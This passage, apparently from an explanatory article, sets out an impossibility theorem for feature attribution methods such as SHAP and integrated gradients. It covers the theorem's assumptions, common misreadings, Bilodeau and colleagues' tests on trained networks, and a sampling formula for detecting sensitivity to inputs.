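We cannot tell from either score whether a small change in x would change the output. The theorem extends this to any two behaviours near the actual input. Any rule for guessing the behaviour from the scores has a worst-case success rate for each behaviour, taken over the possible models. These two rates add up to at most 1, so the rule is no better by this measure than tossing a coin.

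The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously around its actual value and that some reference values lie outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. As in the table, the proof adjusts the model far from the actual input until the score has the desired value.

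A nonzero score from exact integrated gradients, or from exact Shapley values with reference values for absent inputs, proves that the function depends on that input somewhere, apart from the kinks mentioned above. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that these methods credit null inputs. But a nonzero score doesn't prove that the input matters near its actual value, and an input with a score of zero may still be relevant. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim, because SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the two properties that the theorem concerns.

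People draw the conclusion that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't cover this case directly, because it assumes continuous inputs and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But the inference can still fail. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise, both inputs have a Shapley value of zero when both are on, even though switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

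The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They checked whether the methods could tell if raising an input by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests used single pixels, so they provide little evidence about whether the methods can find important regions.

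The gradient has an advantage on such questions because it measures the effect of small changes directly. If the changes are small enough, it always gives the right answer. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on many altered inputs, which the theorem does not restrict. They assume a known limit L on how fast the output can change. If some value within a range of width δ changes the output by at least ε, then n randomly chosen values reveal this with probability

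1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. They calculate that varying ten inputs together takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach a probability above 90%, because the change might appear only for a particular combination of values. The formula counts values on both sides of the point where the output changes most, so it overestimates the probability if that point lies at the edge of the range.
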